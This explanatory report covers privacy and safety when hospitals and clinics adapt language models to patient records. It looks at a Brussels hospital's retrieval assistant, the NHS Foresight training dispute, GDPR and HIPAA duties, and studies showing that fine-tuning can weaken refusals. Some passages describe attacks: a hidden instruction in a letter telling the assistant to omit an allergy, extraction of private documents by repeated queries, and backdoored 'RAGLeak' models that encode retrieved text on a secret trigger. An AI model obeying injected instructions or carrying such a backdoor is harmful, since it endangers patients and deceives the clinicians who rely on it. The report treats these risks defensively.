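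Deletion works similarly. Before using a stored copy of an outside document, the software checks which documents are currently available on the Brussels network. If another hospital withdraws a letter, it drops off the list and the assistant stops using it. To remove the same letter from a fine-tuned model, the hospital would have to retrain without it or try unlearning, which isn't guaranteed to remove it. Even with retrieval, deletion is incomplete, because anything an earlier answer quoted from the letter stays in the conversation backups for decades.

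### What the pilot and rollout measured

Saint-Luc first tried the assistant with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties, then opened it to physicians, nurses and students across the hospital.

| | Pilot | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Regular use | 64% daily | 54.6% at least weekly |
| Looking up specific information | 29.2% of conversations | 36.8% |
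| Summarizing records | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Drafting notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Help with diagnosis or other decisions | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Answers that users rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |

The pilot physicians were volunteers, and Griot and colleagues acknowledge that curiosity may explain some of the physicians' enthusiasm. Use was lighter after the rollout, at about 15 conversations per person over five months, but it grew steadily. Stanford's undated profile, *Maxime Griot*, reports more than 2,000 users.

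These figures show that hospital staff will use such a tool. They give little indication of whether its answers are right, because the team learned of errors mainly through voluntary ratings. In the pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. They labelled only one a hallucination. That answer mentioned that palliative care was under consideration, which was true but was not in the record. The team deliberately did not measure time saved or effects on patients.

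Omissions were a more common complaint, raised in six ratings. In one case, the hospital's system had not indexed pathology results correctly, so the software never fetched them. A doctor who doesn't know a report exists is unlikely to notice it is missing from a fluent summary.

The ratings are also an unreliable count of errors. One physician gave an answer a thumbs up and then commented that it had misreported the details of an eye operation.

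After the rollout, users submitted only 190 ratings. Griot and colleagues warn that this makes it doubtful that users will keep supervising a tool once it becomes routine. They suggest reviewing random samples of conversations and using a second model to check for unsafe answers. At Saint-Luc's rate, a small office that asked 100 questions a week would get about one rating.

### The staff and equipment behind it

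The hospital's server has eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and cost $400,000, although the hospital also uses it for diagnosis coding, research and model training. Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware for a smaller model that only answers questions would cost less than $50,000.

The team doesn't report how many staff were involved, but the project drew on medical leadership, lawyers, cybersecurity teams, a data protection officer and physicians who tested each version. Griot trained in both computer science and medicine. The team wrote the web application and the software that fetches records and builds prompts, and assembled much of the rest from open-source programs.

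Before launch, the hospital formally assessed the data protection risks. It also notified Belgium's medicines agency that it was using the assistant as an in-house medical device. New models must pass a medical exam benchmark and a set of standard tasks before physicians try them on real work.

The assistant runs without internet access, except that its search of the hospital's own procedures and guidelines uses Microsoft's cloud. Griot and colleagues report that those files contain no patient information and that no patient data leaves the hospital. Anyone copying this design should check what the search query contains, since a doctor's question can include a patient's details.

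Other tools of this kind also come from large institutions. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) lists systems in use or in development at Stanford, Penn, Duke and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

### What retrieval leaves open

Saint-Luc's assistant restricts access to records only as much as Epic's permissions do. If a hospital lets every nurse open every chart, an assistant that inherits those permissions will summarize any chart for any nurse. Snooping becomes faster, because an employee no longer has to read 20 documents to find the sensitive one.

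The conversation log is a second collection of sensitive records. An attacker who steals a fine-tuned model has to extract facts from it and guess which are true, while a stolen log contains questions and answers about patients in plain text. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, includes users' prompts among the places where such systems can leak.

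The documents can also mislead the model. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that the model will process. A letter from outside the hospital could contain a hidden instruction to leave out an allergy. Griot and colleagues don't report testing for this. Their design limits the damage, because the token restricts the assistant to one patient's records and the model can't send data over the internet, but a distorted answer could still harm that patient. Records can also mislead the model without an attack. A diagnosis that someone ruled out years ago may still be in the latest note, copied forward from visit to visit.

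When many people can search one shared collection, a user can also extract private documents by asking repeated questions. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that returning only documents closely related to the question reduced this leakage but left a substantial amount. A dishonest model publisher is also a risk here. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes tampered models that respond to a secret trigger by hiding retrieved text in their answers in coded form.

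Finally, a model can have the right documents and still get the answer wrong. At Saint-Luc, the assistant found the data for a bleeding-risk score but misread one component, which refers only to active bleeding.

### When fine-tuning is still worth it

Retrieval is the better choice for questions about individual patients, even apart from privacy, because a model fine-tuned in March can't contain the results of a blood test from April.

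The choice between fine-tuning and retrieval is closer when a model needs general knowledge or a particular way of answering. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 150 questions of the kind patients ask after surgery. Three clinical experts judged the answers without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The untuned model was right 68% of the time, the fine-tuned model 92.7%, the model with retrieval 91.3%, and a model with both 97.3%.

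The gap between fine-tuning and retrieval is two questions out of 150. The improvement over the untuned model is probably overstated, because that model received no instructions about declining questions unrelated to surgery, which made up 30 of the 150. Another weakness is that 50 of the test questions, including those 30, appeared word for word in the data used to choose the models' settings. On the clinical questions alone, only the combined version was clearly better than the untuned model.

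The experiment used a Google model in the cloud and public patient leaflets, so it doesn't measure how either method performs on private records. But it suggests that an institution could sensibly combine the two. Fine-tuning on public or invented examples would teach the model how to answer, and retrieval would supply the facts about each patient, so no patient's history would enter the weights.

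Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, reviewed 35 clinical studies and recommended fine-tuning for narrow classification and retrieval for answers based on guidelines. The evidence is weak, since they judged 25 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, but the advice makes sense. A model that sorts referrals into urgent and routine has to learn a pattern from many examples, which it can't do by looking up one document. Its answer is also a single word, so it can reveal little about anyone's history.

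Retrieval doesn't always help, either. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested four models already fine-tuned for medicine. They averaged 67% on radiology questions with or without ordinary retrieval, and reached 75% only with a version that searched and reasoned in several steps.

Limited hardware is another reason to fine-tune. Retrieval can add thousands of words to every prompt, and the model has to be good enough to find the answer among them. A small fine-tuned model that processes one report at a time needs much less memory.

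Needing output in a fixed format is a weaker reason to fine-tune than it used to be. Saint-Luc uses structured decoding, which limits the model's output to text that fits a set template. A clinic that wants the same five fields from every report should try this before training a model.

### What a smaller institution could copy

A small clinic does not need a 235-billion-parameter model. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* tested models offline on 1,664 questions about 183 patients, mostly in Finnish. A 70-billion-parameter model answered 95.3% correctly, and a 30-billion-parameter model, which fits on a single graphics card when compressed, did about as well.

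Saint-Luc's most useful design choice is to start every question from one patient's open chart. The hospital connected the assistant to Epic through a standard called SMART on FHIR, and according to Griot, most record systems support the underlying FHIR data format. A clinic could ask its software supplier whether a local assistant can connect this way and inherit each user's permissions. Setting up the connection would still take someone with technical skills, most likely the supplier or a contractor.

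Without such a connection, a staff member can open the chart and paste the relevant notes into a local model. This is slow, but it keeps the existing permission checks and needs no new software to fetch records. It may be enough for the clinic that wants help with referral letters. The visit notes already contain most of the facts, and two or three sample letters with invented patients can show the model the clinic's style. If the drafts are good enough, the clinic has no reason to train on its 5,000 old letters.

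The clinic should also check whether the rules on medical records apply to conversations, then decide how long to keep them. It should avoid the easiest way to set up retrieval, which is to copy every letter into one folder that all staff can search. The receptionist could then read the psychiatrist's letters, even though no model had been trained on them.

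## The NHS Foresight model and permission to train

An institution may lack permission to train a model even if it keeps the model on a secure system and leaks nothing. Family doctors in England feared that researchers had lacked permission to train the Foresight model on the records of about 57 million people, close to the country's whole population. Nobody has reported a leak, but NHS England, which runs the public health service, paused the project in June 2025 after the doctors objected, and it was still on hold more than a year later.

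### What the researchers built

Foresight works with medical codes instead of sentences. An expert team from University College London and King's College London turned each patient's record into a dated sequence of codes for diagnoses, operations, medicines and other events. The model learned to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next token. The researchers can estimate a patient's chance of, say, having a heart attack within a year by having the model continue that patient's history many times.

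NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The published counts differ. A poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, while the team's slides give 57 million and about 8 billion.

Press reports, including *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025), described Foresight as a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. The slide deck *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025) shows that the team used only Llama's design. The model's parameters started as random numbers, and it has its own vocabulary of medical codes. It has 243 million parameters, while the smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion. Training took four days on eight GPUs.

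Foresight was therefore trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned. It started with no knowledge of language or medicine, so everything in its weights comes from patients' records. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize only a fraction of those records: about 875 million bits, or 15 bits per person, roughly enough for one code each. It could still have stored long stretches of a few unusual histories.

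### How Covid records came to train it

The dispute concerned one of the datasets, which came from general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors. Each GP practice is the legal controller of its patients' records (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026). In 2020 the NHS began collecting coded GP records from across England for pandemic planning and research. The collection covered the full coded history of every patient who hadn't opted out and was for Covid purposes only, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential.

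The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), coordinated a research consortium that had access to this dataset to study Covid and heart disease. Foresight began in 2023 under the consortium's existing agreement.

Most GPs probably first heard of the project in May 2025, when its partners announced it to the press. The NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes a model that could help shift the health service towards prevention by predicting heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses. Near the end, it mentions that the model's scope "is currently restricted to Covid-related research". medConfidential later wrote that the partners had barely mentioned this limit at first and edited their pages after the outcry. The current wording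 is therefore weak evidence of what the public learned in May.

On 29 May the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England to ask it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

### What the doctors objected to, and how NHS England replied

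David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse, in *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, that GPs hadn't known the Covid data was training an AI model, and that it was unclear whether the project had followed the correct process. The RCGP shared the concern about purpose. GPs are responsible for the data, and the college wanted to be sure nobody was using it "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The doctors did not allege that anyone had misused or exposed a record.

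NHS England responded mainly by describing its controls. It told Digital Health News, in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), that approved researchers had worked under a data sharing agreement inside a secure environment, and that NHS staff check all results before they leave it. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. These controls are strong protections against a leak, and far beyond what a clinic could build, but they have little bearing on whether the GP data was available for this purpose.

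NHS England also said that an advisory group of GPs had reviewed the agreement. According to official minutes quoted by medConfidential, the group did so in June 2020 and July 2021, at least 18 months before Foresight began. It had apparently considered the consortium's general agreement but never this project, which is consistent with the doctors' surprise.

Whether Foresight counted as Covid research is harder to settle. The team planned to test how well it predicted about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a Covid infection, and that test clearly counts. But the finished model can predict any event in its vocabulary, and the team's slides list hospital planning and simulated clinical trials among its potential uses. Limiting the data to one purpose doesn't limit what a model trained on it can do, so someone has to enforce the purpose limit each time the model is used.

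The project's purpose also affected patients' right to refuse. ZME Science reports that the project excluded people who had declined to share their GP records, but that this refusal didn't cover records of hospital visits or vaccinations. England has a wider national opt-out, which the NHS did not apply to pandemic work. medConfidential accepts that exception for genuine Covid projects. If Foresight was not one, it used some people's records against their stated wishes.

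medConfidential further disputed the idea that removing names had taken the records outside data protection law. Its example is a woman who has given birth three times. The dates of the births stay in her record, and the combination is almost certainly unique, so someone who knows it could find the rest of her history. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, also acknowledged to the press that nobody could be completely certain of anonymity in such detailed health data.

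### Where the review and complaints stand

NHS England's data protection officer began a review in June 2025. That month, according to medConfidential, NHS England closed the separate route through which HDR UK had been approving the consortium's projects. NHS England's advisory group examined the projects still awaiting approval and declined to support most of them. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) record that the group later received a spoken update on Foresight in a confidential session.

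Little has become public since. In September 2025 the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's log of information requests. The fullest account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, a party to the dispute. Its *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO found NHS England, not HDR UK, to be the data controller, which removed the basis of the complaint against HDR UK. It adds that the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) notes that the investigation report does not seem to be public.

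medConfidential still disputes the finding about HDR UK. It points to an August 2026 preprint on Foresight, which tells anyone who wants access to the data to contact HDR UK first. That is thin evidence, because an office can receive applications without deciding them. The consortium's published procedures support medConfidential better, since they say that its own board decides whether to approve each project.

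According to medConfidential, the government also issued a new legal direction in 2026 allowing wider reuse of the pandemic GP data. This could make a similar project easier to approve, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier training was lawful. The preprint reports that the researchers had trained several versions of Foresight and run first evaluations before the pause, but had not yet asked to export any results.

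### Purpose limits and a clinic's old letters

The same legal question arises for the imagined clinic that wants to train a model on 5,000 old letters. The main law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU. Both require an organization to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes.

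The organization judges compatibility by considering how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards it will use. The clinic has a reasonable case if it trains a model only to write the same kind of letter for its own patients. The case weakens if it shares the adapter with other clinics or sells it, since patients who came for treatment are unlikely to expect that. Removing names before training counts in the clinic's favour.

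Besides compatibility, the clinic needs a legal basis for the training. Because health data gets extra protection, the clinic must also meet one of a short list of further justifications, such as providing care or carrying out research with safeguards. It has to tell patients about the use in its privacy notice. Doctors' duty of confidentiality applies as well, and national rules differ.

Both versions of the GDPR generally treat scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which data was collected, if the researchers have suitable safeguards. This general allowance doesn't settle the Foresight dispute in the researchers' favour, because it doesn't cancel the specific promise to use the GP records only for Covid. A law firm or school should likewise check its contracts and the promises on its old forms before it trains a model on its files.

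### Who is responsible, and what they must assess

The controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. It must be able to show that the use is lawful, answer people's requests about their data and report serious breaches. Foresight involved several universities, a charity and a national health body, and the parties were still arguing about who the controller was after the model had been built. A clinic that trains a model on its own letters is the controller. A contractor that trains the model on the clinic's instructions is a processor and needs a written contract. If the contractor keeps the letters to improve its own products, it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal justification.

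Before high-risk processing starts, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written description of the planned use, why it is necessary, the risks to the people in the records and the measures against those risks. Large-scale use of health data always requires one. The GDPR's preamble suggests that a single doctor's ordinary patient records are not large-scale, but the ICO also expects an assessment when an organization combines AI with sensitive data. A UK clinic should therefore assume that it needs one. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the clinic must consult the ICO before it begins.

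medConfidential's most useful criticism of Foresight belongs in such a document. It complained that the project had no plan for showing that the finished model didn't contain personal data.

### When the trained model is itself personal data

If a model is personal data, the law covers the weights as well as the records used to make them. Emailing an adapter to a partner could then count as disclosing patient data, and losing a laptop with the adapter on it could be a reportable breach. Patients could ask the clinic to correct or erase what the model holds about them.

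Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that language models don't store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns it into numerical relationships. On that view, data protection law applies to the training and to the model's answers, but not to the weights. The results from Yale and the family practices make this hard to accept for fine-tuned models, because the models tested reproduced long passages from patients' notes.

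The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It decided that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should judge each case. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass both parts of a test:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
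- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant too.

The test covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that a few employees use on a closed system may need less testing than one that anybody can download. The board expects developers to document their precautions and to test against known attacks, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text. In July 2025, France's regulator published practical guidance on running such tests.

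By this standard, the family-practice model is personal data. The Munich model is less clear-cut, but the hospital couldn't safely call it anonymous without tests that use the model's weights. A clinic that has run no tests has even less evidence to show a regulator.

The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. A regulator can order the developer to delete the data or, in serious cases, the model. An organization that uses another developer's model should make reasonable checks, such as whether a court or regulator has found that the model was trained unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't normally make later use of it unlawful. The opinion doesn't cover the special protections for health data, whether data collected for one purpose may be used for another, or impact assessments, so it answers only part of the clinic's question.

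In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that records with names replaced by codes are not personal data for every recipient, because some recipients have no realistic way to identify the people. The case involved the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency. The coded letters are still personal data for the clinic, because it holds the patient register and can identify its own patients.

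Two copyright rulings in November 2025 depended on whether a model contains its training material. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies of them. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures it had trained on. Both courts treated memorization as a fact about the particular model, which is close to the European board's approach, though neither case concerned patients.

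The board's opinion does not bind the UK. In its guidance on AI, the ICO accepts that a model can contain personal data by design or by accident, and that people's rights may then extend to the model. The ICO also treats coded records as personal data, as medConfidential notes in its complaint. medConfidential wrote in 2026 that everyone involved in Foresight, including the health authorities, now agrees that the training records were personal data.

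### Training on a provider's own records in the United States

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, has no specific rule for training AI. It lets a hospital or clinic use identifiable records for treatment, payment or "health care operations" without asking patients. Operations include improving the quality of care and running the organization, so training a model to draft the clinic's own letters probably qualifies. The clinic must then use only the minimum information necessary, which is a good reason to remove insurance numbers and addresses that the model doesn't need.

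Research, which aims to produce knowledge that applies beyond the institution, generally requires each patient's written authorization or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. The same training run could therefore count as health care operations if a clinic wants better letters, but as research if a doctor designs it as a study for publication. HIPAA does not restrict properly de-identified records. A therapist's separate notes on counselling sessions usually need the patient's authorization even for internal use, and state laws can be stricter.

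An outside company that trains the model for the clinic must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that restricts what the company does with the records. The clinic must also protect the trained model. In a proposed security rule published in January 2025, the US health department wrote that HIPAA protects patient information in AI training data and in prediction models that providers maintain.

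American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models too. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's health information without their parents' permission. The company had to delete the data and any algorithms built with it.

### Weill Cornell and Loma Linda

Two recent US incidents show how research staff can overstep their permission on projects smaller than Foresight. Weill Cornell Medicine in New York learned on 6 September 2026 that people had put radiology patients' information into AI tools for a machine-learning project. Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that they did not have the patients' permission and violated the institution's privacy policies. Weill Cornell published a notice on 5 November, 60 days after the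 discovery, the maximum HIPAA allows for notifying patients of a breach.

The information included medical record numbers, examination dates, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no patient names or addresses. Such files are not anonymous under HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, which lists record numbers and exact dates as identifiers, though a researcher might easily have thought they were. Weill Cornell found no evidence of unauthorized access or misuse. It suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. It is unclear from Stempniak's account whether anyone trained a model on the records or only processed them with existing tools, so the case is evidence about permission, not memorization.

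In the second case, the study did have approval from the institution's ethics board. Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, disclosed that on 25 May someone working on the study had uploaded a patient file to an outside AI platform by mistake. The file may have contained birth dates, record numbers and details of orthopaedic care. Loma Linda asked the platform to delete it.

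## Refusal of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with poisoning someone. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even if every training example is harmless, so a clinic that has permission to train on its letters may still end up with a model that answers requests the original would have refused. The finding dates from 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on everyday instructions and got more harmful answers from both.

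Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how large the loss is and how reliably researchers can measure it. The team, at the National Research Council Canada, fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general questions and answers. They used 14,624 examples from a version of each collection without any safety-related questions, which is about the number of letters in the radiation oncology project. They compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter and trained them with LoRA for five epochs, as a clinic with one graphics card might. They ran each training job five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements such as the order of the examples.

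The team then gave each model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test that covers 44 topics, from threats and fraud to unqualified medical advice. Another AI model judged whether each answer substantially helped with the request.

Every model helped with substantially more harmful requests after fine-tuning, whichever dataset it was trained on. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most variable case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, models from otherwise identical runs helped with between 73% and 82% of the 440 requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

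Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. On average, the fine-tuned Llama models gave more harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but results from different runs overlapped so much that someone who had trained only one model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference to the Mistral models.

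Even a single model can respond inconsistently to the same request. One fine-tuned Llama, when asked for insults aimed at Asian students, scolded the user the first time and wrote xenophobic abuse the second. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

The percentages also count some harmless answers. When a user asked for insults for a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, a fine-tuned Llama replied with a mild remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as helping.

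A bigger problem is that the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to versions without any chat or safety training. If the team used those versions, the models would have refused few harmful requests even before fine-tuning, and part of the increase may simply come from learning to follow instructions. The study is good evidence that results vary by chance, but weaker evidence of how much fine-tuning weakens refusals in a properly trained chat model.

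### Measuring safety alongside usefulness

A year later, the same research group repeated the work with chat versions of the models and got a much milder result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies chose their training settings almost arbitrarily. An institution would keep the version that does its job best, so that is the version whose safety matters.

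The team fine-tuned four models on four tasks with checkable answers, and also on Alpaca. It tried four LoRA settings for each combination and saved a copy after each of five epochs. It then gave the saved models 1,840 harmful requests from four public tests and used Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, to judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful, before fine-tuning and for the most accurate version on each task.

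| Model | Before fine-tuning | Maths problems | Science questions with reasoning | Science questions with one-letter answers | True-or-false reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The models became much better at their tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 46% to 68% on the maths problems. Apart from the two very high Qwen figures, the largest increase in the share of harmful answers was just under 8 percentage points, and the others were below 3. The share fell in five cases.

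The two high figures were largely a measurement error. Models trained to answer with a single letter also answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. One model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard classified that answer as unsafe. A clinic that trains a model to sort referrals into urgent and routine could get an alarming score for the same reason, so someone should read a sample of the answers before trusting the score.

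Whether fine-tuning seemed to make a model more or less safe could depend on the test. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B looked much safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench requests, but less safe on another set of 500 clearly harmful ones. The result also depended on the judge used to score the responses. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while SORRY-Bench's own judge checks whether the model complied with the request. As Llama 3.2 1B went through more training, its Llama Guard score often improved while its score from the SORRY-Bench judge got worse.

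The two Canadian studies also had different results for longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful answers increased or stayed at their raised level with each epoch. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that they generally rose in the first epoch or two and then declined, for reasons the team can't yet explain. Stopping early reduces memorization but could leave a clinic's model at its least safe point, so the clinic has to test the exact version it plans to use.

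### Medical data and models in public circulation

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, report a much larger drop in refusals after training on medical material. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions. The resulting model answered 79% of the medical questions correctly but complied with 33% to 38% of the harmful requests in each of three tests. This experiment didn't include the untuned model, but in a separate experiment in the same paper that model complied with 7%, which suggests roughly a fivefold increase.

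The medical content of the training data does not seem to be the cause. The same model complied with 34% to 39% of harmful requests after training on maths problems, and with about as many after training on general instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same model on the same maths problems, but Llama Guard flagged only 6.9% of its answers. The two teams used different harmful requests, judges and training settings. Their results differ so much that a clinic can't use a published percentage to predict how often its own model will comply.

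Testing a fine-tuned model with harmful requests from its own field may reveal failures that general harmful requests miss. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The three based on Llama 2 each refused all 100 general harmful requests, but the medical one complied with 29% of harmful medical requests and the legal one with 17% of harmful legal requests. The team did not test the original models on these medical and legal requests, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of the failures. A law firm that tested its model only with requests about bomb-making and computer viruses could still wrongly conclude that it was safe.

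Some institutions will download a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. At Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited a selection of these models in *Safety Direction Adapter*. Their main comparison covered eight fine-tuned relatives of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen 3 1.7B. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, the Llama relatives averaged 4.9 points below the original chat model, which scored only 55.8. The Qwen relatives averaged slightly above the original Qwen chat model.

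One of the eight Llama models was the version released before chat training, not a fine-tune of the chat model. It is the same version that Fraser and colleagues' links lead to, and it scored 17.5 points below the chat model. Without it, the average loss for the Llama group falls to 3.1 points.

Individual models differed far more than the averages suggest. A Qwen model fine-tuned for coding lost 13.5 points, and one fine-tuned to operate other software gained 18.5. A Llama model whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9, which casts some doubt on the scoring. Three AI judges labelled each answer, and they all agreed only 22% of the time.

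The audit can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. But developers' published descriptions poorly predicted how their models scored, so an institution should test a downloaded fine-tuned model as carefully as one it trained itself.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

The simplest explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve refusals. Training reduces the loss on the clinic's letters, none of which is a refusal. It will change the parameters that help produce refusals if doing so makes those letters even slightly more probable.

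Refusals also depend heavily on how an answer begins. Han and Takahashi cite research that attributes the weakening of refusals after fine-tuning partly to safety training that shapes only the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to begin every answer with "Dear colleague" may be less likely to begin one with "I can't help with that".

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on the content of the training answers or occurs with any fine-tuning. They had the untuned Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on them. The model gave far fewer harmful answers than after training on the original answers, so unfamiliar content or style seems to matter more than the mechanics of LoRA and compression. They also cite a study in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage, and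 a clinic's examples might well contain lists of diagnoses or medications.

Other researchers have looked for the change inside the model. When a chat model processes a harmful request, its internal activity shifts in a characteristic direction, and this shift helps trigger a refusal. Chhabra and colleagues compared the medical version of Llama 2 with the original chat model. In the medical version, harmful and harmless requests produced more similar activity, and the signal for refusal was about a quarter weaker at the layer they examined. Almost all of that weakening came from changes in earlier layers. Asif and Amiri describe a similar change in Llama 3.1 8B, but their main measurements come from a model trained on ten harmful examples, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on ordinary data.

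Another explanation is that training a cautious model to answer harmless requests it refuses by mistake can also weaken its refusal of harmful ones. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this effect in all three chat models they tested, although under some conditions it hardly carried over to harmful requests. Ordinary harmless data caused a comparatively modest loss of refusal in their experiments.

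This could matter for institutions whose records deal with abuse, drugs or self-harm. A chat model might decline to write about a child's injuries or a suicide attempt, and fine-tuning on letters about these subjects would train it to write them anyway. Wang and colleagues used general instructions, not institutional records, so it is only an inference that such letters would weaken refusals more than letters about knee operations would. Before fine-tuning, an institution could check for this risk by measuring how often the original model declines the prompts in its training set.

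### Repairs that need no retraining

Two methods from 2026 try to restore refusals after fine-tuning. Both start from the original chat model, which still refuses harmful requests. The researchers record that model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, average the activity for each group, and take the difference as the refusal direction, r. They then adjust the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen activity in that direction.

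Chhabra and colleagues call their method SPECTRA. For a weight matrix W, the repaired matrix is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

where α sets the strength of the repair and W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful prompts. An ordinary request should hardly activate that part, so the repair should have little effect on it. The table shows how often the five public models complied with harmful requests from their own field, and how their refusals of 1,000 harmless instructions changed.

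| Model | Complied before repair | Complied after repair | Change in wrongly refused requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.78% | 11.56% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.45% | 7.05% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.44% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.83% | 7.04% | +1.3 |

The repaired medical models did as well as before on two sets of medical questions. The Gemma finance model, which improved most in safety, lost 5 percentage points on a general reading test. An attacker who added a specially optimized string of text to the prompt could still get the legal model to comply with harmful requests 43% of the time after the repair, down from 66%.

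SPECTRA avoids the computation that retraining requires, but it still takes expertise. The team chose the strength and other settings separately for each model, so the results are probably better than a first attempt would achieve. Someone also has to extract the refusal direction and edit the weights, which most clinics couldn't do without a contractor.

Han and Takahashi's method, Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), would be easier to use. Specialists extract the directions from the original chat model only once. For the small models, this took one to two minutes on a single data-centre GPU. They save the repair as an adapter that anyone can attach to or remove from other fine-tunes of the same model. The table shows the average change in points on three scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

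| Original model | Fine-tunes repaired | Safety | Willingness to answer harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
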